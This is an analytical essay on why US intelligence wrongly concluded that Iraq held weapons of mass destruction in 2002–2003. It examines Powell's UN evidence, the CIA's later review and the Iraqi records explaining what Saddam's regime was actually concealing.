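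## How Iraq's behaviour was read in 2002 and 2003

The United States accepted that the tunnels its experts had searched at Kumchang-ri were empty. In Iraq, UN inspectors entered more than 300 sites in the winter of 2002–2003 and found no stockpiles of forbidden weapons, but the United States invaded in the belief that Iraq had them. According to a summary by Britain's Iraq Inquiry, the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's weapons capability had essentially ended in 1991, although Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild it once UN sanctions were gone.

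### From the October estimate to the invasion

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a statement of their shared view. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear program, and would probably have a nuclear weapon before the end of the decade, according to the National Security Archive (2013), a research organisation that publishes declassified documents. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear program because it did not find the evidence compelling. The estimate was an important basis for Congress's vote that month to authorise force, according to AFIO (2014), an association of former intelligence officers.

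On 8 November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a last chance to comply and defined what would count as a further breach. Inspectors returned on 27 November after four years away. Hans Blix led UNMOVIC, the UN body that had replaced UNSCOM, in searching for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, handled the nuclear inspections. On 7 December Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, maintaining that it had no prohibited weapons.

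Inspectors found 12 empty chemical warheads on 16 January 2003. Blix and ElBaradei reported to the Council on 27 January, and US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented his government's case there on 5 February. Blix and ElBaradei reported again on 14 February. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Council that three months of inspections had produced no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program. The invasion began on 19 March.

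### How the analysts reasoned

The analysts argued that Iraq had lied about forbidden weapons for years and still behaved like a government with something to hide. They also assumed, usually without saying so, that nothing except weapons was valuable enough to justify years of sanctions and the risk of an invasion, so they concluded that Iraq had weapons.

The first premise was true. The second depended on how analysts interpreted ambiguous conduct, and they had little recent information. In a report published by the CIA, a review group led by Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the agency, found that the analysis relied heavily on information acquired before late 1998. For most of the next four years, no inspectors were in Iraq to check for changes.

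The estimates still grew during that time. In December 2000 the agencies put Iraq's stock of chemical agent at 100 tons or less, according to three senators who added their own views to a report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2006). In *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, Powell (2003) gave a "conservative estimate" of 100 to 500 tons, a range that began at the agencies' earlier maximum.

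Powell also argued openly from Iraq's record. Iraq had been buying equipment that could serve either industry or weapons. He conceded that Iraq would claim an innocent purpose, but asked why anyone should give it the benefit of the doubt, given its history. That history was a good reason to distrust Iraq's explanation, but a weaker reason to believe that any particular pump or filter was for making weapons.

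### How the CIA explained its mistake

In 2006 the CIA's Office of Iraq Analysis completed a secret review, *Misreading Intentions: Iraq's Reaction to Inspections Created Picture of Deception*. The National Security Archive (2012) requested a copy after noticing a footnote in the Senate report and waited almost six years to receive it, with much of the text blacked out.

The review traces the error to 1991. Iraqi leaders had expected inspections to last a few weeks. When the inspections proved more intrusive than expected, the leaders panicked and secretly destroyed much of what they had not declared, along with the records that could have proved its destruction. Iraq therefore had no evidence when it later tried to show that it had complied. Each hidden item that inspectors uncovered seemed to confirm that Iraq intended to keep forbidden weapons.

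According to the review, Iraq's leadership feared after Husayn Kamil fled in August 1995 that he would reveal whatever it was still hiding. It decided that it could not keep up extensive weapons programs and widespread deception under sanctions, and it adopted a policy of disclosure and better cooperation. The CIA's reviewers, who worked from captured documents and interviews, concluded that Iraq's major concealment activities ended that year.

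American analysts missed the change partly because Iraq's outward behaviour altered only slightly and because Iraq dishonestly blamed everything on Kamil when it made its new admissions. The admissions also looked like more of what the CIA called "cheat and retreat", Iraq's earlier pattern of hiding things and giving ground only when inspectors caught it. In passages quoted by Time, the reviewers described Iraq's moves towards transparency as "clumsy but genuine" and said that these moves seemed to confirm that Iraq could and would conceal forbidden work. The National Security Archive's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012) quotes the central admission that analysts had not spent enough time considering whether Iraq had changed and whether its statements by the end of 1995 were "for the most part, accurate".

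Iraq's disclosures in 1995 showed that it had hidden far more than inspectors knew, which made further secrets seem likely. But a government that had decided to stop hiding things would also have made such disclosures. Analysts gave weight to the first interpretation and hardly considered the second. They might have distinguished the two by checking whether evidence found in later years concerned work done before or after 1995. New evidence of old work would have fitted both interpretations, but a government still running weapons programs should eventually have left some evidence of recent work too.

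When Iraq's admissions brought more scrutiny, its leaders became more convinced that the inspections were political and would never get sanctions lifted. This gave them less reason to cooperate, and analysts took their reluctance as further evidence of weapons.

The reviewers blamed what they called analytic liabilities. One was that once a party has proved an effective deceiver, that knowledge weighs heavily in every later judgment about it. Another was that analysts concentrated on weapons, which mattered most to Americans, and thought too little about what a paranoid dictatorship would most want to protect. Their account is persuasive, but it comes from the agency that made the mistake, and the reviewers already knew the answer. Some signs of change that look clear in captured Iraqi files would have been faint or invisible in Washington in 1996.

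### The three intercepts

At the Security Council, Powell played recordings of three conversations between Iraqi officers. He presented all three as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons from the inspectors.

The first conversation took place on 26 November 2002, the day before inspections resumed. A colonel and a general in the Republican Guard discussed a "modified vehicle" from a company called al-Kindi and what to say if an inspector saw it. The general was worried that the unit had something left. The colonel replied, "We evacuated everything." Powell pointed out that the colonel had not said "destroyed" or "handed over".

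This conversation was the strongest evidence of concealment among the three, because the officers wanted to hide a particular object from the inspectors. But neither of them said what the vehicle was for. Powell relied on al-Kindi's past work on prohibited weapons to suggest an answer. He also described the general as incredulous that the unit had such a vehicle. That fits poorly with his claim of a policy of deception set at the highest levels, unless the government kept information from its own generals.

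The second conversation was from 30 January 2003, two weeks after the inspectors found the empty warheads and ten days after Iraq promised to search for more. In Powell's version, an officer at headquarters told an officer in the field to "clean out" the scrap areas and abandoned areas and make sure nothing was there. The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018) compared this with the State Department's official translation, in which the officer refers only to a message "to inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas" and says nothing about cleaning them out or making sure nothing was there.

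The difference changes what the conversation shows, because Iraq would have ordered inspections of scrap heaps for forbidden ammunition if it was keeping its promise. Even in Powell's version, the officers say some forbidden ammunition might be there "by chance", which is an odd way to speak of a stockpile they are hiding. According to Powell, the headquarters officer also told the other to destroy the message. That is more suspicious, although an army that feared an accusation might also want such a message destroyed.

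In the third conversation, one officer told another to remove "nerve agents" wherever it appeared in the wireless instructions. Powell said the speaker was forceful and repeated himself because he feared someone was listening. He then stated what he took the officer to mean: "Don't give any evidence that we have these horrible agents." In These Times' *The Proof Is in the Padding* printed the State Department's transcript, which does not contain that sentence. In the transcript, a colonel dictates a few words at a time and a captain repeats each phrase back, as people often do over a bad radio link. The magazine found that a widely read summary of the speech had confused Powell's paraphrase with the officers' own words.

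*The Iraqi Perspectives Project*, a study done for the US military after the invasion using captured Iraqi records and interviews with former officials, found that in late 2002 Saddam decided to give inspectors full access to avoid giving President George W. Bush an excuse for war. His government then tried to remove all traces of its former weapons programs. The researchers think the nerve-agent conversation probably came from an order to do this. American intelligence had learned of another instruction from the same period to search the area around a headquarters camp for chemical agents, make sure it was free of chemical containers and write a report.

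Iraqi officials had reason to worry about remnants of past weapons programs. In 1996 the head of the Iraqi Intelligence Service had told subordinates to make sure their sites held no equipment, studies or even books related to making prohibited weapons, but inspectors still found remnants there. In *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, Helfont (2023) also concludes from the Iraqi records that the government feared remnants of a long-ended program would cause a false alarm.

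A government hiding nerve agents might delete the term from its radio instructions, but so might one that got rid of its nerve agents years ago and never updated the paperwork. The deletion was therefore weak evidence of weapons. It also fit poorly with Powell's claim that Saddam had recently authorised his field commanders to use chemical weapons, because an army preparing to use nerve agents would need to refer to them by radio, though it could have switched to a code word.

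The captured records do not completely clear Iraq. In December 2002 an Iraqi intelligence officer escorting the inspectors wrote that Russian and Turkish scientists at one site had hidden when the team arrived, and asked what to do if the IAEA confronted them. The researchers acknowledge that the orders to clean up do not explain every such event.

Some American officials had doubts about this sort of evidence before the speech. State Department analysts who read a draft objected to an intercept in the section on nuclear weapons, calling it "taken out of context" and "highly misleading", according to *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq* in the Los Angeles Times.

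### Empty sites and prompt access

Powell attributed the inspectors' failure to find weapons to Iraq's concealment. He showed two satellite pictures of bunkers at Taji, a munitions depot. He called a security post and a decontamination truck in the first picture sure signs that the bunkers held chemical munitions. In the second, taken on 22 December as inspectors arrived, the truck had gone. He said that Iraq had "sanitized" the bunkers and might have been tipped off. He also said that trucks had appeared at close to 30 sites shortly before inspections began, and he called this "house cleaning", though he admitted that the United States did not know precisely what Iraq was moving.

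Blix looked at the same evidence from Taji and drew no conclusion from it. He told the Council on 14 February that Iraq had declared the site and would have expected an inspection there, that the two pictures were taken several weeks apart, and that the movement of munitions "could just as easily have been a routine activity". Iraq's foreign minister quoted this five days later in his reply to Powell, *Letter from Iraq to the UN Secretary-General* (Sabri and Aldouri, 2003). The letter is Iraq's defence of itself and claims, for instance, that the inspectors had never faced any obstacles, but its quotations are still useful because they show how much Powell left out.

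The two men also described Iraq's cooperation very differently. Powell spoke of "a deliberate campaign to prevent any meaningful inspection work". Nine days later Blix reported that UNMOVIC had carried out more than 400 inspections at more than 300 sites, all without notice, and that Iraq had always provided access promptly. They were partly talking about different things. Powell complained that scientists would give interviews only with an official present, that Iraq's list of weapons staff was incomplete, and that Iraq refused to allow flights by U-2 reconnaissance aircraft. In January Blix had credited Iraq with cooperating on practical arrangements but said that it still did not appear to have genuinely accepted disarmament.

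Iraq agreed to the U-2 flights on 10 February, five days after Powell called its refusal a violation. The flights would have made it harder to move weapons before inspections, so a government that was moving weapons had more to lose by agreeing than one that was not. An observer who already believed in "cheat and retreat" would still see the agreement as another retreat under pressure.

Missing records were another source of disagreement. Powell cited UNMOVIC's figure of 6,500 unaccounted-for bombs from the Iran–Iraq war, which would have held about 1,000 tons of chemical agent. Blix warned the Council not to jump to the conclusion that these weapons existed, but said it could not exclude the possibility. He thought Iraq should hand them over if it had them and provide credible evidence if it did not. Powell told the Council he had evidence that Iraq's chemical weapons had once existed, and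 that Iraq had provided no evidence that they were gone. He then said without qualification that Saddam had chemical weapons.

ElBaradei went further than Blix in Iraq's favour. Powell quoted his remark that the December declaration gave no new information on certain questions outstanding since 1998. In the full passage, ElBaradei also said that the declaration matched what the IAEA already knew of Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, and that the outstanding questions were not unresolved disarmament issues. He believed that intrusive inspections could establish whether a state had a nuclear weapons program even without its full cooperation. This is more plausible for nuclear weapons than for chemical or biological ones, because nuclear material leaves durable traces.

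Powell had a serious reason not to treat empty sites as proof that Iraq had no weapons programs, since the inspectors' first searches in 1991 had missed its nuclear weapons program. He also argued that Iraq had hidden its chemical weapons work inside civilian factories so well that inspections would be unlikely to find anything. But if that was true, inspections that found nothing could not support his case either.

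A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depended on this point. Suppose an analyst is initially 80% sure that Iraq has weapons, and thinks an Iraq without them would have a 95% chance of getting through three months of inspections without a significant find. If the analyst thinks an Iraq with weapons would have a 40% chance of doing the same, the lack of a find should lower the estimate to about 63%. If the analyst puts that chance at 90%, because Iraq is so good at hiding things, the estimate should fall only to 79%. In both cases, the analyst would still think that Iraq probably had weapons.

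The CIA's reviewers eventually gave weight to the failure to find evidence of weapons programs. Postwar investigators had found Iraqi records of other damaging matters, including genocide and the use of chemical weapons. The reviewers reasoned that a large operation to hide active programs would have left at least some stray references in the files, and there were none. At some point, they wrote, the absence of evidence does become "the evidence of absence". Inspectors in March 2003 had seen much less of Iraq than the postwar investigators had, so their results supported only a weaker version of the argument.

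### What the official inquiries found

The WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in 2005. It found no indication that the intelligence agencies had distorted the evidence, and concluded that the analysts had told the president what they believed but "were simply wrong". It criticised them for treating the assumption that Iraq had kept its weapons as almost beyond rebuttal, though it did not blame them for starting from it. It said this led them to accept dubious reports that fitted the assumption and explain away reports that did not.

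The Senate's intelligence committee had been harsher the year before. Its chairman, Pat Roberts, said the assessments were wrong, as well as "unreasonable and largely unsupported by the available evidence", according to the National Security Archive (2004).

In Britain, Lord Butler's committee reported in July 2004 that it was surprised officials had not re-examined the quality of their intelligence in early 2003, when UNMOVIC's inspections kept producing generally negative results. John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry found in 2016 that neither the Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for British ministers, nor the policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had prohibited weapons or programs.

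### Was the inference reasonable at the time?

The strongest defence of the analysts is Jervis's view that even sound reasoning would have pointed to weapons, because that conclusion fitted Iraq's history better than the alternatives people could imagine at the time. To be right, an analyst would have had to propose that Saddam had secretly destroyed his weapons, got rid of the proof, told the truth about it in a way that nobody could believe, and then risked his rule over weapons he did not have. Few readers in 2002 would have found that more likely than that Iraq was lying again.

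The defence is stronger for chemical and biological weapons than for nuclear ones. Iraq had once made chemical and biological weapons in large quantities, could not prove that it had destroyed them all, and could have hidden a new effort in ordinary factories. But IAEA inspectors had dismantled its nuclear program in the 1990s, and *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?* argues that American agencies never considered that the inspectors might have succeeded. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not find the case for a revived nuclear program compelling, so a more careful reading was possible at the time.

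That defence does not cover the certainty with which officials spoke. Powell told the Council that there could be "no doubt" that Saddam had biological weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a research institute, objected that Council members needed proof that Saddam had the weapons and Powell had not given them hard evidence. It said they needed little convincing that Saddam was a liar or that he was violating resolutions.

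### Did policy drive the war?

Some critics think that the quality of the inference mattered little because the Bush administration had already chosen war. Their best-known evidence is the Downing Street memo, a British record of a meeting on 23 July 2002. Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just returned from Washington and reported that officials there now saw military action as inevitable and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". The foreign secretary, Jack Straw, called the case thin. The meeting took place more than two months before the October estimate and four months before the inspectors returned.

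The critics have a weaker case if they mean that officials forced analysts to believe in the weapons. In December 2000, before Bush took office, the agencies already judged that Iraq retained stocks of chemical and biological agents. According to the National Security Archive (2005), the Kerr group found that even under constant pressure to find links between Saddam and al-Qaeda, analysts held to their judgment that no operational relationship existed. The belief in the weapons also seems to have been sincere among those who went to look for them. Pollack's *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* reports that David Kay, the principal adviser to the Iraq Survey Group, said everyone who entered Iraq had expected the search to be easier.

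*Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?* answers this objection with a version of the argument that dates the politics back to 1991. On this view, successive administrations had cast Saddam as a leading enemy and, from the mid-1990s, had wanted him gone, so for a decade analysts worked in a setting where only one conclusion was ever considered. If so, the early estimates were a result of the politics and not evidence against its influence. This is hard to test, because Iraq's record of lying would have pushed analysts towards the same conclusion. The chapter also points out that the American inquiries of 2004 and 2005 examined the agencies and not how policymakers used their work. The WMD Commission's finding that analysts did not distort the evidence therefore reveals little about how officials presented it to the public.

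The inference from concealment to weapons probably explains why the agencies were wrong and why so many members of Congress and foreign governments found the case believable. The commitment to remove Saddam probably better explains why the inspectors' reports of February and March 2003 changed so little. In November 2001, a year before the inspectors returned, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld prepared notes for the general who would plan the invasion. They listed possible reasons to start a war, including a dispute over weapons inspections, and added: "Start now thinking about inspection demands." An Iraqi refusal could have provided a reason for war whether or not it was good evidence of weapons.

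## What Iraq was concealing instead

Iraq was mostly telling the truth when it declared in December 2002 that it had no prohibited weapons, but it could not prove this, mainly because of an order Saddam Hussein had given in July 1991.

### The secret destruction of 1991

That spring, Saddam's son-in-law Husayn Kamil had met senior weapons scientists to decide what Iraq should declare under the cease-fire terms. According to *Cheaters Dilemma*, an Oxford talk by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2023) based on Iraqi and UN papers, the scientists advised full disclosure because nobody could hide programs with thousands of employees. Kamil decided to declare only what he thought outsiders already knew. Iraqi intelligence officers complained in memos that they could not keep up cover stories for so many large sites, even for a few months.

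The plan began to fail in June, when inspectors photographed the trucks carrying calutrons. Iraq still had thousands of undeclared chemical weapons and some undeclared biological ones. In July, according to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam ordered Kamil to destroy large numbers of them without telling the inspectors. Iraqis burned some, blew up others and poured chemicals into the ground, but did not document what they had done.

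*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), quotes a later CIA judgment that Iraq hoped to make its false declarations "correct in a legalistic sense". Once the weapons were gone, Iraq could truthfully say it had none. When Iraqi officials began to admit the destruction in 1992, they gave another reason. They said they had feared an attack if they revealed more weapons, including some that other countries had never suspected. Several said this independently, though Braut-Hegghammer leaves open how far to believe them.

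The inspectors were trying to account for every rocket and warhead, but the fragments they could examine could not show how many weapons there had once been. Good records might have helped but would have exposed other secrets. Pauly reports that Iraq hid papers on how it had used up and destroyed its Scud missile propellant, because they would have shown that it had made its own oxidiser, one of the ingredients. The security services had carried out much of the destruction, and Iraq did not want to discuss those services either.

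Amir al-Sa'adi, an adviser to Saddam who dealt with the inspectors, later said the secret destruction had harmed Iraq as much as the invasion of Kuwait had. After his capture, Saddam also told his American questioners that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake. When they asked whether failing to disclose everything had been a mistake too, he called it a good question but never answered it.

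### Was Saddam bluffing Iran?

The best-known explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned him, learned after weeks of interviews that Saddam had feared an Iranian invasion. According to Helfont, Piro concluded that Saddam had given up his weapons but left some doubt about this as a deterrent. An Iraqi general interviewed for a study commissioned by the US government called this "deterrence by doubt".

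Formal models of ambiguity show that the idea makes strategic sense, and Saddam did worry about Iran. His secretary told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam had spoken of Iran's growing nuclear threat. Saddam had led his own generals to believe that he had "something in his hand". When he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, they were surprised and morale dropped.

However, a motive for bluffing doesn't show that Saddam bluffed, and Helfont reports that scholars have found no trace of such a strategy in millions of pages of captured Iraqi records. In the late 1990s, Saddam told a closed meeting of the leadership, "We have nothing; not even one screw." The general who coined the phrase later withdrew it, saying that Western media reports had influenced him and that Saddam had never even hinted at having the weapons. Pauly, who also used the captured records, found no new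 evidence for the bluff.

Helfont adds that Iraq had told the world for a decade that it had no forbidden weapons. This is weaker evidence, since a government relying on doubt about its weapons would be unlikely to announce that it was violating the cease-fire. The lack of any trace in private records counts for more, because Saddam habitually recorded meetings with his advisers. It is still not conclusive, since the Iraq Survey Group believed he would have discussed forbidden weapons with as few people as possible.

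Saddam's decision in late 2002 to give inspectors full access is also hard to reconcile with a bluff. He told even the Republican Guard to show inspectors its battle plans if they asked. But by then he had more to fear from an American invasion than from an Iranian one, so the decision is weaker evidence of his motives in the 1990s.

The explanation seems better established than it is because people have reached it more than once. UN inspectors suggested it to Washington and London as early as 1992, and American investigators returned to it after the invasion. Braut-Hegghammer points out that some of the same people were involved both times, so the later judgment is not independent confirmation. Helfont objects that the explanation excuses the American agencies too easily by suggesting that they reasoned well and Saddam tricked them.

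### Protecting Saddam and his security services

Helfont finds firmer support for an explanation by the weapons scholar Gregory Koblentz. Saddam relied on the Special Security Organization to protect him from coups, partly by spying on his other spies and on members of the ruling Baath Party. He had also trusted it to hide weapons in 1991. When inspectors later demanded a full account of that deception, Iraq could give one only by opening the agency to foreigners. This was a real risk to Saddam, because the United States had already attempted a coup and penetrated the inspections.

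Officers of the agency told the Iraq Survey Group that before inspectors came to their sites, Saddam's son Qusay had them hide orders from Saddam, contingency war plans, staff rosters, financial data and anything about Saddam's family. They kept the papers at home and brought them back after the inspectors left. Another former officer's list included photographs of senior officials, papers on prisoners and human rights abuses, and documents referring to a "Scientific Directorate". The last item might have concerned weapons, but a dictatorship would have reason to hide the others whether or not it had banned weapons.

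To an outside observer, this looked like the concealment of 1991, because officers were again removing papers just before inspectors arrived. The papers removed in 1991, however, had described weapons programs.

Saddam refused inspectors access at least once because he feared for his life. He believed that inspectors could pinpoint his position for American bombers. In late 1998, according to a former high-level official, he ordered his men to keep inspectors out of a Baath Party headquarters for that reason, not because it held anything forbidden. On another occasion, he left a presidential site by the back gate as inspectors arrived.

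Other activities that looked like hiding weapons programs were meant to protect the armed forces. The army kept moving air defence equipment so that cruise missiles would not hit it. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, said that the committee that dealt with inspectors never expected this to look suspicious. Managers in the arms industry also hid records of illicit purchases of conventional weapons from firms in Russia, Belarus and Yugoslavia.

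Iraq's reluctance to allow private interviews with scientists, which Powell cited as a sign of guilt, may have had a similar cause. A former official of the National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi body that worked with the inspectors, said the regime saw any such meeting with foreigners as a threat to its security.

Much of this evidence comes from detained officials, who had reasons to play down their part in weapons programs. Their lists of what Iraq was hiding are still fairly believable, because the officials admit to hiding evidence of other abuses. Security concerns best explain the confrontations of 1996 to 1998, when UNSCOM was searching sites connected with Saddam's closest associates. They explain much less about Iraq's false declarations of 1991, when it still had weapons to hide.

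### The cheater's dilemma

In an earlier article, *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), Braut-Hegghammer identified a problem Iraq's leaders faced from 1991 to 2003 in deciding how much to reveal. Further revelations made it unlikely that sanctions would be lifted, but continued denial also kept them in place.

Aziz and Kamil argued in the spring of 1995 over whether to admit to a biological weapons program, after UNSCOM confronted them with evidence of it. Aziz wanted to admit to the program and hoped that France and Russia would then press for relief from sanctions. Kamil objected that Iraq had disguised its biological weapons within its declarations about chemical ones, so an admission would lead inspectors to reopen every file. In July, Iraq admitted to making biological agent but denied putting any of it into weapons, which was hard to believe given how much it had made. Braut-Hegghammer describes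 this partial admission as a bureaucratic compromise.

Pauly thinks Braut-Hegghammer's account blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. In his view, a threat works only if its target believes compliance will end the punishment, and Iraq's leaders increasingly doubted this. In August 1991 Saddam complained to advisers that he had given up his weapons and the Americans had given him nothing in return, "not even a piece of bread". Rolf Ekeus, the first head of UNSCOM, later said it would have been politically impossible for American leaders to lift sanctions.

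American officials eventually said much the same in public. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 a new law made overthrowing Saddam's government American policy. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. The two scholars' accounts are compatible, since Braut-Hegghammer also treats Albright's statement as the end of Iraq's hopes, and is surprised that those hopes lasted so long.

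According to Pauly, Iraq usually admitted what it thought inspectors already knew and concealed the rest. Kamil's flight to Jordan in August 1995 is a good test of this because it changed what outsiders knew when international support for sanctions was already weakening. Within days, the director of Iraq's monitoring body had listed the programs Kamil knew about and noted which ones Iraq had declared. Iraq then disclosed all of them, though a government with active programs might have done the same.

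Even when Saddam decided to cooperate, his subordinates did not always obey. Braut-Hegghammer found that senior officials spent hours pleading with their staff to believe that the orders to cooperate were genuine. Some employees hid valuable papers, such as centrifuge designs, in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall. In 1997 the minister of military industrialization, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, made his employees certify, on pain of death, that they had no documents or equipment from forbidden programs, and they handed over rooms full of papers.

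Parts of the government also deceived each other. The Iraq Survey Group found that the monitoring directorate had destroyed missile equipment that Huwaysh's organisation had rebuilt in violation of UN resolutions, so his organisation hid some of its purchases from the directorate. A centrifuge design in a scientist's garden, or a false entry in a purchasing file, was therefore weak evidence of what Saddam wanted.

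Saddam may not have known everything his officials were doing. In 2001 he asked Huwaysh whether he had any programs Saddam didn't know about. Huwaysh suspected a test and said no. Braut-Hegghammer thinks questions like this came from leaders who could not fully control their scientists, though she accepts that others could take them as a sign of interest in new weapons.

Iraqi documents from 2002 contain some of the best evidence that officials were not protecting active programs. Early that year, officials considered answering American and British accusations by publishing Iraq's old weapons declarations in newspapers. They objected that publication might violate non-proliferation treaties, expose former suppliers and reveal military details of Iraq's missiles. According to Braut-Hegghammer, none objected that it would reveal a current program. They might not have known about a very secret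 program, but the scientists and intelligence officers in the correspondence were among the people most likely to know.

When Iraq had to submit a new declaration that December, its officials left out some historical facts they had declared before, because they feared someone would present them as violations. The omissions made Iraq look as if it was still hiding something.

### Two disputes in 1998

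On 18 July 1998, inspectors searching the operations room at Iraqi Air Force headquarters found a document about the use of chemical munitions in the Iran–Iraq war. The chief inspector asked for a copy because the document could help them work out how many munitions Iraq had left. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the Iraqi officials agreed, but then offered only a censored copy or permission to take notes. When the chief inspector objected, they snatched the document away.

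Husam Amin, the head of the monitoring directorate, later said that Iraq would not release anything that documented its use of chemical weapons because it feared that Iran would sue for compensation. Aziz said instead that the document contained sensitive details of how Iraq had delivered the weapons. Either concern would have led Iraq to withhold the document even if it had no chemical weapons left. A government with hidden weapons would have had the same concerns, as well as a reason to stop inspectors from checking the numbers. The seizure was therefore only weak evidence of hidden weapons.

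The incident also fits poorly with a policy of deliberately creating doubt. If Saddam had wanted outsiders to suspect that Iraq still had chemical weapons, a document that cast doubt on its account of them would have been useful to him. Instead, a court imprisoned the brigadier who had failed to hide the document while inspectors waited at the entrance for more than an hour. Saddam then set up a committee to remove records of past forbidden programs from the arms industry. In this dispute, Iraq feared that Iran would bring a legal claim, which a bluff would not have prevented.

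The other dispute concerned the nerve agent VX. In April 1997 UNSCOM took samples from the remains of missile warheads that Iraq had secretly destroyed. Laboratories found breakdown products of nerve agents, particularly VX, and some samples also contained a chemical used to stabilise it. American tests in February 1998 confirmed the results, but later French and Swiss tests were inconclusive. Iraq insisted that it had never managed to make VX well enough to put it into weapons, and claimed that someone had tampered with the samples sent to the United States.

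If the positive results were correct, Iraq had lied about what the warheads contained before it destroyed them. The results would still have been only indirect evidence that Iraq had any VX in 1998. Iraq's angry denials did not help settle the matter, since it would have made them whether it was lying or believed the accusation was false. Al-Sa'adi cited the Arabic proverb "You overlook many truths from a liar" and said that Iraq's officials "lost faith" in UNSCOM after the VX dispute.

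The inspectors took both discoveries as proof that concealment was continuing, while Iraqi leaders decided that further cooperation was futile. On 5 August Iraq suspended cooperation, and on 31 October it halted all of UNSCOM's work. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that relations would probably have broken down whether or not Iraq still had forbidden weapons. If so, the breakdown had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of whether Iraq had such weapons.

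### The intention to rebuild

Saddam had not given up his interest in these weapons. Several former officials told the Iraq Survey Group that they had heard him say, or had inferred, that he would resume work on them after sanctions ended. According to his secretary, he told scientists in 1991 to "preserve plans in their minds". Aziz thought Iraq could have had such weapons within two years of the end of sanctions.

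The evidence that Iraq intended to rebuild its weapons programs is stronger than the evidence that it prepared to. The Iraq Survey Group called the evidence for a strategy of preserving the means to rebuild "extensive, yet fragmentary and circumstantial". Ja'far Diya Ja'far, a former science adviser, said the only step Iraq had taken was to keep its scientists in the country. In 1999 Saddam asked how long it would take to start producing chemical weapons. Huwaysh told him Iraq could make mustard gas within six months, but Saddam never followed up. Braut-Hegghammer found that when scientists proposed new weapons work in the early 2000s, officials told them not to proceed because it would violate UN resolutions.

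Iraq did have a prohibited missile program, though not the chemical, biological or nuclear programs that most worried its accusers. In 2002 it began mass-producing the al-Samud II, which had flown 183 kilometres in tests, exceeding the 150-kilometre limit. It built 76 before the war. Iraq disputed the missiles' true range but began destroying them on 1 March 2003, on the inspectors' instructions. The Iraq Survey Group did not rule out that some older weapons also remained, but not enough to matter militarily.

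Saddam's hope of rebuilding explains some of the early concealment. In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was defying the UN more to keep its options open than to avoid exposing its past. Braut-Hegghammer considers that judgment sensible at the time but says nobody seriously reconsidered it later. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's centrifuge research, also believed at first that the cover-ups would preserve the nuclear program. By 1993, according to Pauly, he had concluded that they were more a reaction to foreign pressure, because the inspectors had removed the machinery the program would have needed.

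### Guilty of something else

The cheater's dilemma probably explains more of Iraq's conduct than the other accounts, because it covers both the false declarations and the admissions that failed to satisfy anyone. The refusals to let inspectors into palaces and security offices seem more likely to have been meant to protect Saddam. There is little evidence that he obstructed inspectors to keep Iran uncertain about his weapons, though he may have been content with that uncertainty.

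American analysts were right that Iraqi officials felt they had something to hide. They erred at the third step of the four-step analysis from Myers, the Florida bank robbery case, which infers from a suspect's consciousness of guilt that the guilt concerns the crime charged. Myers might have fled because of a different robbery in another state. Iraq's case was harder to judge because many of its secrets concerned the same kinds of weapons at an earlier date. Papers about nerve gas that officials were caught hiding were linked to the accusation, but they could have been about weapons that no longer existed.

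Even some of Saddam's ministers were unsure whether Iraq had anything left. In the autumn of 2002, after President Bush had threatened action at the United Nations, Saddam asked them, "What can they discover, when we have nothing?" One minister, Huwaysh, told the Iraq Survey Group that he began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something after all, because he could not understand why the United States would make such threats without irrefutable information. American officials, meanwhile, were treating Iraq's nervousness as evidence of weapons.

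## Fear that inspectors are spies

Saddam Hussein's fear that inspectors would help American bombers find him had some basis, because inspectors looking for weapons also learn things an enemy would want to know. To search a building without warning, a team needs to know where it is, how to get in and which unit guards it. Inspectors also learn the names of scientists, whom they interview to check a declaration. After years of travelling around a country, they know where its air defences are and how fast its guards react to strangers. In Iraq, the security forces that had hidden weapons in 1991 also guarded Saddam, so anyone who listened to their radios to find weapons might find him too.

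Iran has complained about the IAEA's handling of its scientists' names. In January 2012 a bomb in Tehran killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant. Iranian officials said that he had recently met IAEA inspectors and suggested that his killers had used information from the agency. Nobody has publicly proved this, but suspicion of a leak could be enough to make a government hesitate to hand over more names.

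### How American intelligence used UNSCOM

Much of the American help to UNSCOM was open and legitimate. According to TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999), UNSCOM asked governments for help in 1992, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane with a crew and gave it satellite photographs. At least 40 other countries contributed. Many sent intelligence officers to serve on the teams, and Russia sent a senior KGB officer.

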